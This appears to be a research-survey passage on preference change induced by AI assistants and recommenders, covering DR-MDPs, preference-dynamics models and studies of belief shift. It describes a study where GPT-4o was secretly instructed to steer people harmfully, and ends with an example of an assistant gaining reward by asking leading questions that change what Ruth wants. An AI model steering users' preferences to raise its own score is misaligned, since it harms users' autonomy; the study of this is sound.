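Suppose the assistant again starts at 50% for each of its two hypotheses and Ruth picks the cabin. Under the static-preference assumption, its belief that she prefers the cabin rises to 73%. If every question also has a 10% chance of reversing her preference afterwards, the belief rises to only 68%, because her preference may have changed since she answered. If the question instead switches 10% of people who preferred the city to the cabin, and changes no one else's preference, the belief rises to 76%. The assistant is then more confident about what Ruth wants now, partly because its question may have changed her preference. Its belief that she preferred the cabin before the question is still 73%.

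Ruth's preference might also shift before she answers. Suppose she prefers the city by one unit, and hearing the question has a 20% chance of turning this into a one-unit preference for the cabin. She will then pick the cabin 36% of the time instead of 27%. A learner that used the logistic model and assumed a fixed preference would eventually estimate that she prefers the city by about 0.6 units, which is not her preference before or after the question.

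### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate changing preferences with the example of Bob, who does not believe in conspiracy theories but could come to. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The original Bob scores a step −100 if the system shows him the content and +10 if it does nothing. The influenced Bob scores the same actions +100 and −100. Each set of scores applies whichever state Bob is in, so the original Bob would want the system to withhold the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the influenced Bob would want to see it even if he stopped being one.

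Over three steps, the totals are:

| Policy | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the influenced Bob | Judged by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 300 | 100 |

In the last column, the first act of influence scores −100 and the next two score +100 each. After two steps, doing nothing would be ahead by 20 to 0, so influence has the higher total only from the third step.

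The two Bobs disagree about the best policy, and no compromise is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when the person in condition $\theta$ judges every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every reachable } \theta$$

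where a reachable $\theta$ is one that at least one policy has some chance of producing.

A change in preferences creates ambiguity only when it changes which policy is best. If Ruth already preferred the cabin, and a month of questions makes her like it twice as much, she would still book the same weekend under her earlier and later preferences.

A sceptic could object that the example depends on convenient numbers, and that Bob should have scored becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 if it would be so terrible for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the original Bob adjust his score to outvote the influenced Bob. The influenced Bob could then raise his own score, and the adjustments would never end.

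The objection does affect the last column. If all of the original Bob's scores were ten times larger, doing nothing would be the best policy there for any number of steps. But the first two columns would still favour opposite policies, because rescaling one Bob's scores does not change how he ranks the options. Normative ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on comparing how strongly the two Bobs feel, although adding their scores does.

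### Why putting θ in the state does not settle who judges

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by including Bob's condition $\theta$ in the state. A single reward function would then score each pair $(s, \theta)$, and the DR-MDP would become an ordinary MDP.

However, a step can begin with one $\theta$ and end with another. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy video, he starts the step as the original Bob and ends it as the influenced one, so the designer must decide whether the step scores −100 or +100. The most obvious formula uses the $\theta$ at the start of the step, which gives the totals in the last column of the table. Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice ignores the $\theta$ at the end for no particular reason. It also rules out asking what the original Bob would think of the later steps, which is what many people would most want to know.

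They also prove that once a designer has chosen how to score a whole history of states, actions and conditions, an ordinary MDP can always represent that choice by putting the full history into the state and giving the entire reward at the end. A DR-MDP therefore can't express any goal that an MDP could not. Its advantage is that it keeps the different scores separate, so designers have to choose between them openly.

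The scores alone may not be enough to make this choice. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The states, actions and numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want a system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana, and no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

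Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model must have left something out, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice. They also note that the tired Diana may be right to want to be left alone. Their examples assume that the designers already know every reward function and how each action changes $\theta$, so better data would not remove the ambiguity.

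### Rules for how preferences move

The definition of a DR-MDP does not specify how preferences change. Researchers have to supply that rule, and the rules they have studied lead to very different predictions.

In one of the simplest, doing something makes a person like it more. Carroll and colleagues use it for a version of Overcooked, a cooking video game in which a person and a robot prepare soup together. The player cares mostly about the score, where each finished dish is worth 25 points, but also gets up to one point of enjoyment from each onion or plate she delivers. Her $\theta$ is the share of this enjoyment that comes from onions, and it changes as follows:

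$$\theta_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \theta_t) \;\text{ after an onion}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_t \;\text{ after a plate}$$

A player who starts out enjoying only plates has $\theta = 0$. Her $\theta$ rises to 0.5 after she delivers one onion and to 0.875 after three. The robot can't change her tastes directly, but it can stand in front of the plates. Since she still wants a high score, she will carry onions and come to enjoy it. A designer who looked only for attempts at persuasion would miss this kind of influence.

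Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, base their rules for recommender systems on effects known from psychology. One is mere exposure, people's tendency to like things more as they encounter them more often. In one study they describe, students were hostile at first to a person who came to their course covered in a bag, and later became friendly. A simple way to write the effect is

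$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma\,(x_t - \theta_t)$$

where $x_t$ describes what the person has just seen and $\gamma$ is the fraction of the distance that her taste moves toward it. The Overcooked rule has the same form, with $\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Many exposure experiments use material that means nothing to participants, such as Japanese characters for people who don't read Japanese. This ensures that participants haven't already learned to like the material, but Curmei and colleagues point out that it also makes the results hard to apply to recommendations. They consider research on advertising and audiovisual content more relevant. In that research, exposure had a smaller effect when it drew attention to how unfamiliar a product was, with liking rising by only 0.03 points per additional exposure. A designer therefore can't use a single value of $\gamma$ from the psychology literature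 for every kind of content.

Hedonic adaptation works differently. People get used to good things and enjoy them less, which a simple model can represent with a moving standard $b_t$:

$$\text{enjoyment}_t = R(x_t) - b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\,(R(x_t) - b_t)$$

If every weekend is worth 10 to Ruth, her standard starts at zero and $\alpha$ is one half, then her enjoyment is 10 on the first weekend, 5 on the second and 2.5 on the third. It continues to fall toward zero. A learner that asked only which plan she preferred would infer that her taste was stable and miss this decline, because the standard lowers her enjoyment of the cabin and the city equally and the logistic response model depends only on the difference between them.

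Curmei and colleagues also consider operant conditioning, in which people become more likely to repeat behavior that has rewarding consequences. They find its connection to recommender systems less straightforward because of how psychologists have tested it.

In other models, what people see affects them differently depending on what they already like. Dean and Morgenstern study preferences that drift with recommendations in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022). One rule for such drift moves people toward content they like and away from content they dislike:

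$$\theta_{t+1} \;\propto\; \theta_t + \eta\,(\theta_t \cdot x_t)\,x_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a list of weights, $x_t$ lists the features of the recommended item, and $\theta_t \cdot x_t$ is how much the person likes it. The symbol $\propto$ means the rule rescales the new weights to keep their overall size the same. Suppose Ruth's weight on quiet is 0.8 and Sam's is −0.8, and both have a weight of 0.6 on low prices. With $\eta = 0.5$, one recommendation that is purely about quiet moves Ruth's weight on quiet to 0.89 and Sam's to −0.89. Under the exposure rule, the same recommendation would have moved both toward quiet.

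Carroll and colleagues cite Dean and Morgenstern as suggesting that systems should aim to keep preferences stationary. Under the rule above, a single item leaves Ruth's preferences unchanged only if she is neutral about it, or if it exactly matches her tastes or is their exact opposite. Otherwise, the system would have to choose later recommendations to cancel the effect of earlier ones.

Preferences can also switch suddenly. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the example of a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. Work by Basu, Bıyık and colleagues on learning reward dynamics treats such a person as having several moods, each with its own reward function, and models how earlier events move them from one mood to another. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the last stretch of driving, a natural form for this rule is

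$$P(\text{next mood} = k \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{\,v_k \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_j \cdot \phi(\xi)}}$$

The weights $v_k$ set how strongly each feature brings on mood $k$. For example, being cut off by another car might bring on the aggressive mood. The learner has to estimate the $v_k$ as well as a set of reward weights for every mood. Unrelated comparisons would give little information about how one mood leads to another. The researchers therefore use hierarchical queries, which link comparisons so that the answers also carry this information.

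In the last of these models, the person's taste stays fixed and only her knowledge of it changes. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Here the person does not yet know how much she will like each option and finds out by trying them, while the robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. If she judges an option by the average of her experiences, her estimate $m$ after $n + 1$ tries is

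$$m_{n+1} = m_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,(r_{n+1} - m_n)$$

where $r_{n+1}$ is how much she enjoyed the latest one. If Ruth rated her first city trip 8 and her second 2, her estimate falls from 8 to 5, and she may start choosing the cabin. This is discovery, but a learner that sees only her choices could easily take it for a shift. A protective designer might even stop the assistant from suggesting new kinds of weekend, which would keep her choices stable by preventing her from finding out what she likes.

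These rules imply different behaviour for the assistant even in simple cases. If the assistant suggests a cabin every week, Ruth will want cabins more under mere exposure, enjoy them less under hedonic adaptation, and form a more accurate opinion of them under the bandit model. A designer who chose the wrong rule could misjudge even the direction of the system's effect.

### What happens to active querying when preferences change midway

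Most reward learners still have no model of preference change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated how well such learners choose their questions when a person's preferences change partway through, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They focused on moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, because people often form views on unfamiliar dilemmas while answering. In a kidney-allocation study they describe, participants answered 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions, and many varied considerably between sessions in how much importance they gave to patients' features.

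In the main simulations, each artificial person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The learning algorithm used answers to up to 50 comparisons, fitting its estimate of the person's preferences to all the answers so far. The researchers then measured how often it predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 artificial people. They tested three ways of choosing questions. The first selected them at random, the boundary method selected pairs that the current estimate scored as nearly equal, and the Bayesian method selected the questions expected to be most informative.

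The person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Keswani and colleagues tried several kinds of change:

| Change in the person's weights | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the most important feature | With 5 features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 10 more. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30, neither active method beat random questions. |
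| Keeps only one feature, chosen at random | The pattern was similar, but accuracy fell further at the change. |
| Goes from using one feature to using all of them | The trends were similar to those above. |
| Switches to entirely new weights | Recovery was worst. With 5 features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 20 more. With 10, both active methods did as badly as random questions or worse. |

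Before the change, both active methods were always more accurate than random questions. They could lose this advantage after it because they use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Suppose Ruth's assistant has learned that she cares mainly about quiet and price, and is now asking exactly how much she would pay for quiet. If she then starts to care only about travel time, many of its questions will be about a trade-off that no longer matters to her. Random questions would have kept covering travel time.

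Late changes do more damage partly because they leave the learner with more outdated data. If a person's preferences change after 30 of 50 questions, most of the learner's data describes preferences the person no longer has. Keswani and colleagues expect active methods to recover eventually, but people use these methods when they can't ask many questions.

All of these learners gave old and new answers equal weight. The results therefore show how much assuming static preferences can hurt an active learner, but not how well one would do if it allowed for change and discounted old answers. The preferences also changed at fixed times, regardless of what the learner asked. If the questions themselves caused the change, an active learner might do even worse, because it would keep asking about the same few trade-offs.

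Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of randomness. With response noise, a person's weights stay fixed but she makes mistakes when comparing the totals. With preference noise, she draws slightly different weights around a stable average every time she answers. The Bayesian method did better than random questions even under heavy response noise, but under preference noise both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level.

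The contrast may be partly due to how the researchers set the amount of noise. If $\Delta$ is the list of differences between two options' features and $d$ is the number of features, the random variation in the comparison has these standard deviations:

$$\text{response noise: } \sigma \qquad\qquad \text{preference noise: } \frac{\sigma\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Features in the simulations ran from 1 to 10, so for a typical random pair, preference noise would be about four times as strong as response noise with the same $\sigma$. The formulas also suggest a way to tell the two apart. Under preference noise, people should be less consistent when the options differ in many ways, even if their overall preference is equally strong. Under response noise, consistency should depend only on the strength of the preference.

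### What two answers cannot show

On Monday, the assistant asks Ruth to choose between the cabin and the city, and she picks the city. During the week it often asks her to picture quiet mornings, and it mentions that the city hotel is next to a building site. On Friday it asks whether she would prefer the peaceful cabin or the city, and she picks the cabin.

Her change of answer has at least four possible explanations. She may still prefer the city and have answered by mistake. The word "peaceful" may have affected her answer but not her preference. She may have learned something from the remark about the building site. Or the week's questions may have changed what she wants.

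Suppose she preferred the city by one unit on Monday. If nothing has changed and Friday's answer was a mistake, the probability of these two answers is $0.73 \times 0.27$, or about 20%. If the wording, the information or a shift has made her answer as though she preferred the cabin by one unit, the probability is $0.73 \times 0.73$, or about 53%. The answers are therefore some evidence against a mistake, but they don't help in choosing between the other three explanations. Repeating Friday's question wouldn't help either, as long as she remembered the building site, because under all three explanations she would pick the cabin 73% of the time.

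This is an identifiability problem, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more of it does not help. The assistant would need data on which the explanations disagree:

| Explanation | Asked again in Friday's words | Asked in neutral words | Told that the building work is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Usually the city | Usually the city | Usually the city |
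| Response effect | Usually the cabin | Usually the city | Usually the cabin |
| New information | Usually the cabin | Usually the cabin | Usually the city |
| Preference shift | Usually the cabin | Usually the cabin | Usually the cabin |

Each of the last two columns changes one thing about Friday's situation and keeps the rest the same. The last column keeps the word "peaceful". Every row has a different pattern, but Ruth's answers are noisy, so the assistant would need to ask her several questions for each column, and each question might change her preferences.

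Richer answers would reduce the number of questions needed. Bıyık's scale feedback lets people show on a slider how strongly they prefer one option, instead of only choosing between two. If Ruth put the slider far toward the city on Monday and far toward the cabin on Friday, the change would be less likely to be a mistake than if she had left it near the middle both times. The slider would not help with the other three explanations, because wording, information and a shift in her preferences could each change where she puts it.

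Rankings help distinguish changing moods from indifference. If Ruth wants quiet half the time and company the other half, she picks the cabin in 50% of comparisons with the city, just as she would if she were indifferent. Asking her to rank both alongside a seaside town that is livelier than the cabin and quieter than the city would separate the two cases. She would nearly always rank the town second if she had two strong moods, but only a third of the time if she were indifferent. Bıyık uses ranking queries to learn several reward functions from mixed data.

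The questions also have to stay comparable over time. If an active learner offered Ruth cheap cabins in spring and expensive ones in autumn, she would pick fewer cabins in autumn even if her tastes had not changed. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a similar problem in comparing language models. In an invented example, two models were equally good at routine requests, but one was much better at difficult ones. Its excellent replies led users to move on to harder requests, so its overall success rate was lower than the other model's (81% against 87%). Li distinguishes this comparison from one that gives both models the same prompts. A learner could likewise ask a small fixed set of questions at regular intervals. The kidney-allocation study repeated six comparisons in every session, and for some of them, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Repeating questions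 allows researchers to measure this instability, but does not show what causes it.

Even if Ruth's answers fit the last row of the table, the assistant may not have caused the shift. She may be getting older, or a friend may have told her about a wonderful week in the hills. Only an experiment with a control group could separate these causes from the assistant's influence, but it would show the average effect on a group, not what Ruth would have wanted if the assistant had never asked.

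Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn a whole DR-MDP from many people. The system groups people in the same cognitive state, runs reward learning on each group, and uses records of how people moved between states to estimate the transition rule. This assumes that people share the same cognitive states and change in the same way, and that someone can observe each person's state. Learned user models instead infer that state from a person's history, which brings back the problem of Ruth's two answers.

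Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, it changes both when a person learns something new and when their preferences shift. Designers who want to treat these two changes differently have to measure beliefs separately, for example by asking Ruth how noisy she expects the hotel to be.

A learner will always need to make some assumptions. Carroll and colleagues cite work, including a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour. The blundering chess player, for example, might have wanted to lose. Allowing preferences to change adds another possible explanation for everything people do. If $\theta$ could change to any value between questions, a learner could explain every answer by supposing that Ruth's preferences had just changed to match it, and it would have no basis for predicting her next answer.

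## Estimating the shift a system would cause

Other people's histories can help a learner predict how Ruth's preferences will change. If most people who saw a month of cabins went on to choose cabins more often, the next person probably will too. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use such histories to forecast, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences.

Earlier researchers estimated these effects in three ways. Some analysed logs of past use, which cover only the systems that produced them. Some simulated users, with hand-written rules for how their preferences change. Others experimented on real users, which requires influencing people in order to measure the influence. Carroll and colleagues also simulate users, but they learn those rules from logs.

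### Learning preference dynamics from logged choices

At each step, a recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The log contains the slates and the picks, but nothing about what the user wanted. The method assumes that the user also has a hidden internal state $z_t$. This includes her current preferences $u_t$ and anything else that affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects to see next. Each slate $s_t$ can move the state, with probabilities

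$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$$

If designers knew this rule, they could calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the log. In practice they don't know the rule, or even everything that the state contains. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict preferences directly from the history. Its input is $h_t$, all the slates and choices so far, and its output is a probability distribution over what the user will prefer at the next step.

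Nobody can check this belief directly, because the log does not contain preferences. But a response model can turn it into a prediction about the user's next choice $x_{t+1}$, which the log does contain:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1})\,P(u \mid h_t)$$

The last factor is the network's belief, and the one before it is the response model, which the designers have to supply. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable.

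Suppose Ruth's history leads the network to a 60% belief that she will prefer the cabin by one unit next week, and a 40% belief that she will prefer the city by one unit. The next slate offers one of each. With the logistic response model, the predicted probability that she picks the cabin is

$$0.60 \times 0.73 + 0.40 \times 0.27 \approx 0.55$$

If she picks the cabin, training slightly raises the network's estimate of the probability that someone with a history like hers prefers it. If 64% of people with similar histories pick the cabin, the network fits the data best when that estimate is about 80%, because $0.80 \times 0.73 + 0.20 \times 0.27 \approx 0.64$. The network therefore learns how preferences tend to change without anyone writing a formula for the change.

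### Simulating a system that nobody has deployed

To forecast how a new recommender would affect Ruth, the method runs a loop:

1. The network reads her history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new recommender produces the slate that it would show someone with this history.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, so it picks the cabin 55% of the time in the example above.
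4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step.

Each run of the loop gives one possible future. Designers run the loop many times and average the beliefs at each step. They can do the same for every user to see the trend across the population.

Treating an invented choice as evidence about Ruth changes the forecast within a single run, but doesn't by itself shift the average across runs. Suppose slates had no effect on preferences. A simulated choice of the cabin would raise the estimated probability that she prefers the cabin from 60% to 80%, and a simulated choice of the city trip would lower it to 36%. Since 55% of runs would contain the cabin and 45% the city, the average would still be 60%. When the average does move, the network has learned that people with histories like Ruth's tend to change. Some of them might have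 changed under any recommender, so designers have to compare forecasts for the same people under different recommenders.

A forecast that starts from users' current preferences can miss part of the shift, because the existing recommender may already have changed those preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate what would have happened if a user had met a different recommender from the beginning. One network estimates her initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how she would have responded to the different recommender from that starting point. This loses some information because the first network estimates only her initial preferences, not the rest of her internal state.

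### A test with simulated users

Nobody can check from real logs whether the network estimates preferences correctly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. In the simulation, preferences and types of content are directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. Users value an item most when its direction matches their preference. Their preferences start around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. They have to pick an item from every slate.

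The users' preferences follow a rule adapted from a theory by Bernheim and colleagues, economists who model people as partly choosing what to want. After each slate, a simulated user is more likely to adopt a new preference $u'$ if it has a high value of

$$V(u') = E_x\big[\lambda\,(x \cdot u) + (1-\lambda)\,(x \cdot u')\big]$$

Here $u$ is her current preference and $x$ is an item she expects to get. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives her current preference most of the weight. The rest of the formula draws her toward wanting what she expects to get. She expects an exaggerated version of the mix she has just seen, because the simulation cubes each content type's share of the slate and then rescales the results. After a slate with two thirds cabins and one third city trips, for example, she would expect 89% cabins.

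The simulated users also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The consistency parameter $\beta$ peaks at 80°, with a value of 1, and at 270°, with a value of 4. Users get more value from a slate when they choose more consistently, so both peaks attract preferences. With a random recommender, most users drifted toward the lower peak, while recommenders trained for engagement pushed them toward the higher one.

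The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, trained the network on 7,500, and kept the other 2,500 for checking. Their benchmark was exact inference with full knowledge of the rule for how users changed, which is the best that any method could do. The network had to infer that rule from slates and choices, but it predicted preferences almost as well.

It also did nearly as well when the researchers gave it a response model with the wrong consistency values. Larger errors in the response model worsened both its estimates and its predictions of choices. Designers could detect the worse predictions in real data, so Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing response models by how well they predict choices.

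The researchers then used the network to forecast what would happen under a random recommender, which had not produced any of the training data. The network simulated 1,000 users with no real history to start from, and their average preferences moved much as those of 1,000 "true" users did. This is encouraging, but the random recommender was not very new to the network. It always shows the same even mix of content, and half of the training data came from a recommender that showed this mix 80% of the time. About 11% of the trajectories in that half ($0.8^{10}$) would have contained only this mix. The training data therefore probably included several hundred trajectories that looked exactly like the ones the network had to forecast.

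In the harder tests, the network that estimates what would have happened from the beginning was somewhat less accurate than the others, and estimates for recommenders trained to maximize engagement sometimes differed substantially from the true values. Those estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

### What the method needs from real logs

A network can only learn the effect of slates that resemble ones people have already seen. If no past recommender showed anyone ten cabins in a row, any forecast of how that would change people is a guess. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' logs come from enough different recommenders to avoid this problem. But a system trained to change people would probably find unusual sequences of slates that do it well, so forecasts may be least reliable for the most worrying systems.

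The variety also must not depend on things that affect people's choices but are missing from the network's data. Suppose Ruth's recommender shows her cabins because her calendar suggests she is exhausted, and she picks cabins for months. A network trained without the calendar would learn that showing people cabins makes them want cabins, even if her exhaustion was the reason. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since James Heckman's work in the 1980s. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of choices on Netflix, describes the difficulty as telling whether past choices cause later ones or whether both come from differences between people that the data don't show.

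The simulated test avoided this difficulty because the recommenders that produced its training data drew their slates at random, regardless of the user's earlier choices. This made the data closer to a randomized experiment than to a company's logs. The test shows that the method can learn preference dynamics from good data, but how well it works on confounded data is still an open question.

The assumed response model is another weak point. Carroll and colleagues think some such assumption is nearly unavoidable, because existing techniques for learning a response model and hidden dynamics together only work when the dynamics are simple and linear and the size of the hidden state is known. In *From Monolith to Mosaic* (2025), Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera simulated film recommenders with several response models and compared the results with what users chose to watch on their own. They concluded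 that a single response model for all users is too crude.

Checking how well a response model predicts choices will catch some errors, but it can miss the most important one, which is mistaking a change in behavior for a change in preferences. Suppose a new page layout lists cabins first, and people like Ruth now pick them 60% of the time instead of 55% because they tend to click on whatever comes first. If the response model has no term for position, the network can fit the new data perfectly by raising its estimated probability that they prefer cabins from 60% to 72%. It would predict their choices as well as before, but its estimates would show a preference shift that never happened.

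Designers could do without the response model by forecasting only behaviour. They could then predict that people will click on more cabins, but not whether they will want them more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a response model, the method captures only momentary preferences, not long-term ones. They also expect real people to change because of their beliefs about the world, and learning how this happens might take far more data.

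### Applications to real users

No one appears to have published an application of the whole method to real users' logs, though a company could have tried it privately. Several researchers have used real data for parts of the problem. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) presents a model that uses interaction records, including a dataset about books, to learn how people's interest in different categories changes. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a review of this field, notes that the model mainly addresses shifts with outside causes, not those the recommendations produce.

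In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), at the music-streaming company Deezer, modelled how interest in a song rises over the first few plays and then falls. They tested the model by predicting later listening. It captures how repetition affects behaviour and would be useful for forecasting the effects of a recommender that repeats songs more often, but this test does not show that it can predict what a different recommender would cause. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) came closer to designing a recommender around its own influence, looking for recommendations that balance clicks against the risk of drawing people toward harmful content. Their simulation started from real film data but relied on an assumed rule for how users change.

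*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* partly explains why progress is slow. Systems usually learn about people and the features of items from the same records of clicks and ratings. If people's tastes changed while the records accumulated, the estimated features will be biased, and so will any estimate of how the items affect people. Experiments could help, but researchers without access to a real platform have to rely on small studies that imitate one.

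### Predicting belief change after conversations

Researchers have recently tried to predict how conversations with AI models change real people's beliefs. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain for a dataset called PUPPET. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. In four of the six versions, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer the person toward something harmful, such as risky spending, or toward something good for them.

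Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Participants whose model had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. Existing tools for detecting manipulation barely predicted how far someone would move. The best of them, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating:

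| Predicting model | Correlation with actual change | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 (not significant) |

The correlations are well above chance, but the errors are large. Predicting no change for every participant would have given an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o did slightly better than this, DeepSeek about the same, and the other two slightly worse. Many participants' ratings barely changed, so a model that predicts a change for everyone increases its average error, even if it is partly right about whose ratings will change most. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

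The biases were small on a 100-point scale, but the reported effect size implies a net change of only about three points, because people's movements in opposite directions largely cancelled. Llama's bias was nearly that large, so a company that used Llama to forecast the average effect on its users could be wrong by almost as much as the effect itself.

Giving the models each person's demographics, personality scores and values barely improved their predictions, except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42. The models generally predicted best when GPT-4o had used personal details for a harmful purpose, and worst when it had used them for a good one. Shen and colleagues suspect that overt persuasion is easier to predict. All four models are older, and newer ones may do better.

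The task was also easier than forecasting the effect of a new system. The predictors read a conversation that had already happened, but before deployment designers would have to simulate the conversation first, and errors in the simulation would add to the errors in the prediction. The study also measured beliefs rather than preferences, and measured them immediately, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

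*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a better comparison group, whose members read static flip cards instead of talking to a model. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of reading about the topic. But both studies asked everyone for their opinion at the start. If that question changed people's opinions, it did so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

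### Measuring what a question does

The method of Carroll and colleagues could work for queries after only a few changes. The question would replace the slate, the answer would replace the choice, and the new system would be a different rule for deciding what to ask. The response model would need a term for wording. Otherwise the network would treat the effect of a word like "peaceful" on Ruth's answer as a change in what she wants. The method's model of the hidden state allows for influence from the slate but not from the act of choosing, although the psychological experiments suggest that choosing can also change preferences. The network could still learn such an effect if the data contained it, because it takes both slates and choices as input.

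Ordinary logs from an assistant would be poor training data, because an assistant decides what to ask according to what people have said. Randomizing the questions for a small share of users would fix this. Suppose an assistant's developers randomly assign people to different questions about weekends, and a month later give everyone a voucher to book a weekend of their choice. They could then make several comparisons:

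| Groups to compare | What to compare | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded or neutral wording | Answers on the first day | The wording changed answers, perhaps without changing preferences |
| Loaded or neutral wording | Answers to a neutral question a month later | The effect of the wording lasted |
| Cabin question before or after one about money | Answers to the cabin question | Thinking about money affected the later answer |
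| Neutral question or no question | Bookings a month later | Asking at all changed what people did |

The last comparison doesn't need answers from the group that wasn't asked a question, so it can detect an effect that PUPPET would miss. Developers could also ask a random subset of participants what they expect each weekend to be like, to separate changed preferences from new information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment of this kind on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Researchers randomly varied the recommendations and asked people how good they expected films to be before watching them. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that the recommendations changed these expectations, and that the expectations predicted what people watched. Some apparent changes in taste in a recommender's logs are therefore probably caused by new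 information.

The assistant must also not adapt to people's answers during the month. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform's temporary campaign led to lasting changes in engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and kept showing them different content afterwards. If Ruth's assistant learned from her answer and kept suggesting cabins, her booking a month later would show the effect of those suggestions as well as the question.

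A single question may have an effect too small for any realistic experiment to detect. Suppose each question moves Ruth's preference by 0.02 units, and half of any movement remains after 30 days. If she started out indifferent, one question would raise her chance of picking the cabin by only half a percentage point, and an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. After 30 daily questions, if the effects add up, her preference would have moved by 0.44 units and her chance of picking the cabin would be 61%. An experiment would need only about 330 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that change. Comparing a month of questions with a month of none is therefore a better test of whether an assistant's questions change people than measuring the effect of a single question.

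## How a learner can gain by choosing its questions

A month of daily questions could change Ruth's taste without anyone intending it. The risk is greater if the assistant chooses questions based on how satisfied she is afterwards, because a question that changes what she wants can then score higher than one that only reveals what she already wants.

### A leading question that pays

In an invented example, Ruth's assistant is good at booking cabins and bad at booking city trips. If she wants a cabin and gets one, the weekend scores 10. If she wants the city and gets it, the weekend scores only 4, because the assistant always books a mediocre hotel. A plan she doesn't want scores 0. A preference for the cabin is therefore easier to satisfy than a preference for the city. The assistant gives each preference a probability of 50%.

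If the assistant books without asking, the cabin is the better choice and scores 5 on average. If it first asked a neutral question that revealed her preference perfectly, it would book the right plan every time and average $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$.

It could also ask a leading question, such as one that invites her to picture a quiet morning in the hills before she chooses. Suppose this converts half of the people with the hard preference to the easy one, and everyone then answers truthfully. Three quarters of people now want the cabin, so the average score is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 4 = 8.5$. But a quarter of people get a cabin they would have scored 0 before the question. By everyone's original preferences, the average is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 6$.

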